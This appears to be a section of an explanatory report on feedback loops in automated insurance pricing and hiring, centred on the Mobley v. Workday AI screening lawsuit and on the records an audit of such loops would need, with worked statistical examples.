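The focus on external data misses much of the feedback in insurance because it comes through insurers' own records. These include claims records, which omit damage that drivers paid to repair themselves, and records of who renewed at which price. Bans on price optimization restrict one use of the renewal records. Missouri's proposal to require actuarial justification would compare rates with claims that earlier rates had already influenced.

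In 2023 Colorado also drafted a test for life insurers, which would have to estimate customers' race from names and addresses and then compare approval rates and premiums. The result of such a test depends on whether it counts the premiums people were quoted or only those they paid. Suppose an insurer quotes everyone in group A $50 a month. Of 1,000 people in group B, it quotes half $50 and half $80. At $50, 400 of the 500 buy, but at $80 only 50 do. The average quote in B is $65, but buyers in B pay an average of about $53, close to A's $50, because most people quoted $80 didn't buy. A test that counts only premiums paid would therefore miss most of the gap.

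### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can cover years of decisions at many companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, summarizing Reuters reporting). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately. Workday denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that its software discriminated against anyone.

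Mobley's run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about 0.04% of people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. But if they applied for competitive jobs where 2% of applicants succeed, about 13% would get no offer. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need results for whole groups of applicants.

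The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes an alleged feedback loop, in which a Workday tool can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. The complaint also alleges that Workday's algorithms learn only from a company's current employees. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way. Its lawyers told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but at that stage they offered no evidence for this.

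In that order, dated May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof, and its only direct effect was that other applicants would hear about the case. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, that employers can switch its AI features off, and that the effects would vary with each employer's workforce. Lin answered that a "low" match score could count as being denied a recommendation, and that statistics could show the combined effect of one system even if some employers' results looked fair. But combining employers' results could also hurt the plaintiffs, because opposite gaps at different employers can cancel out. Lin also wrote that if software only applies criteria the employer chose, its vendor is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

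On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on an amended version of the complaint without deciding whether its allegations are true. She rejected Workday's argument that California law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere, and allowed a claim that the software can treat signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability or illness to proceed (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. For the same reason, she removed a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026).

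The claim about gaps would be hard to test from resumes alone. The former depot manager's gap came from caring for a parent, but in a database it looks the same as eight months of medical treatment. A court could learn that software penalizes gaps and still not know how often it penalized people who had been ill.

In July 2026 Lin denied Workday an early appeal of her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Private lawsuits now matter more because federal agencies have been pulling back from such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

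On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes so that they could represent other applicants. On November 10, in separate filings, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that two companies built the three disputed features with different data, and that each customer configures them itself. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

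### Who did the software score?

Workday's strongest argument is that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Its lawyers also say the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison wouldn't reveal much even if the software did harm. Suppose employers without it reject 97% of applicants and employers with it reject 98.5%, which halves everyone's chances. Someone who sent ten applications would have a 74% chance of ten rejections from employers without the software and an 86% chance from employers with it, so most people would report ten rejections in either case. People who join a lawsuit about rejections are also likely to have had many from both kinds of employer. Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger,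 because the plaintiffs must eventually show that the software failed to recommend them.

The relevant records exist, at least in part. According to the May 2025 order, Workday hosts the applicant data, can see which customers switched on AI features, and can look up an applicant's match score if the customer agrees. But Workday's contract says that the customer owns its content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday therefore didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data. Some of the employers the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

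The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame. They had a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not demanded records from any of them by January 2026, according to the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

Workday says that the data obtained so far also don't include age, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years or work experience as a proxy for age. Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs sometimes left signs of their age off their applications, which makes such a proxy less reliable.

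Suppose half of the applicants over 40 list a graduation year, and the software recommends 30% of them. The other half leave it out, and the software recommends 45% of them, the same rate as for younger applicants. The overall rate for applicants over 40 is then 37.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.83. An analyst who can identify only the applicants over 40 who listed a year would calculate 0.67. If applicants leave out the year because they expect bias, their response to the software also distorts the data used to check it for bias.

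One of the features, Fetch, creates another gap in the evidence by suggesting past applicants to recruiters filling new jobs. People it passes over haven't applied for the new job, so they get no rejection and have no reason to suspect a system considered them.

### What an audit of feedback would have to record

The records needed to study feedback go beyond the list of scores in an ordinary audit.

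| Record | What it could reveal | Why it is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant's score, date, model version and cutoff, including people the software left out of a search | Whether a gap grows after retraining | Search tools may save only the results they show |
| Every quote, including those that customers declined | Which customers a price drove away | Insurers often delete unsuccessful quotes within a year |
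| Later job performance, claims and spells without work or insurance | Whether a score was right, and what the decision did to the person | These results take years and often end up with another firm |
| The same person's results at different firms | Whether one error follows someone around | Firms have no shared identifier |
| Age, race, sex and disability, stored apart from the score | Whether the effects differ between groups | Firms don't ask, or people don't answer |

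Auditing employers separately doesn't show how many applicants were rejected by more than one of them. Suppose two employers each reject 500 of the same 1,000 applicants. Each audit reports a 50% rejection rate, but the number of people both employers rejected could be anything from 0 to 500. It would be about 250 if they decided independently. Finding the actual number requires matching names across the two employers' records.

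Complete records wouldn't prove what caused a gap, either. An auditor would need a comparison that the firm's usual rule doesn't provide, such as people just above and just below a cutoff, or a few interviews given by lottery. The records would also have to be kept long enough. The EU Act requires employers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which is enough to count rejections but may be too short to find out how the people hired performed.

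Matching people across firms raises privacy problems, some of which have already come up in the Workday case. The court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a three-stage process. People list the employers they applied to, an outside administrator checks whether any of those employers used Workday's AI features, and the lawyers then ask the employers what the software recommended. The administrator is there to keep sensitive information confidential, but applicants still have to accept that the employers will learn their names, which could deter anyone who hopes to apply there again.

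A permanent database of rejections would be riskier. If employers could search it, one company's mistake could count against an applicant at every other company that did, so an audit meant to detect systemic rejection might cause it. An independent body could replace names with codes and publish only totals, though totals for small groups can still identify people.

Auditors could estimate race instead of asking about it, as Colorado's draft proposed, but errors in the estimates hide part of the gap between groups. Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A and 35% of an equally large group B, a ratio of 0.70. If the estimates put one person in five in the wrong group, at the same rate for selected and rejected applicants, the measured rates become 47% and 38%. The ratio rises to 0.81, just above the 0.80 needed to pass.

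In the Workday case, the court made the plaintiffs pay for publicizing the collective action and split the administrator's main costs between the two sides. Firms worry that thorough records will help people sue them. Beeler let Workday withhold its bias tests because the company's lawyers had selected the data and run the tests to give legal advice. She also noted that Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their own lawyers direct such tests. A law requiring firms to hand over their results could weaken that protection, so firms have a reason to oppose it even if collecting the data costs them little.

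The expense would rarely be worthwhile for small employers, since a shop that hires two people a year will never have enough records to detect a loop. A vendor that screens applicants for hundreds of companies might detect one quickly, but under contracts like Workday's it would first need those companies' permission to look for one.
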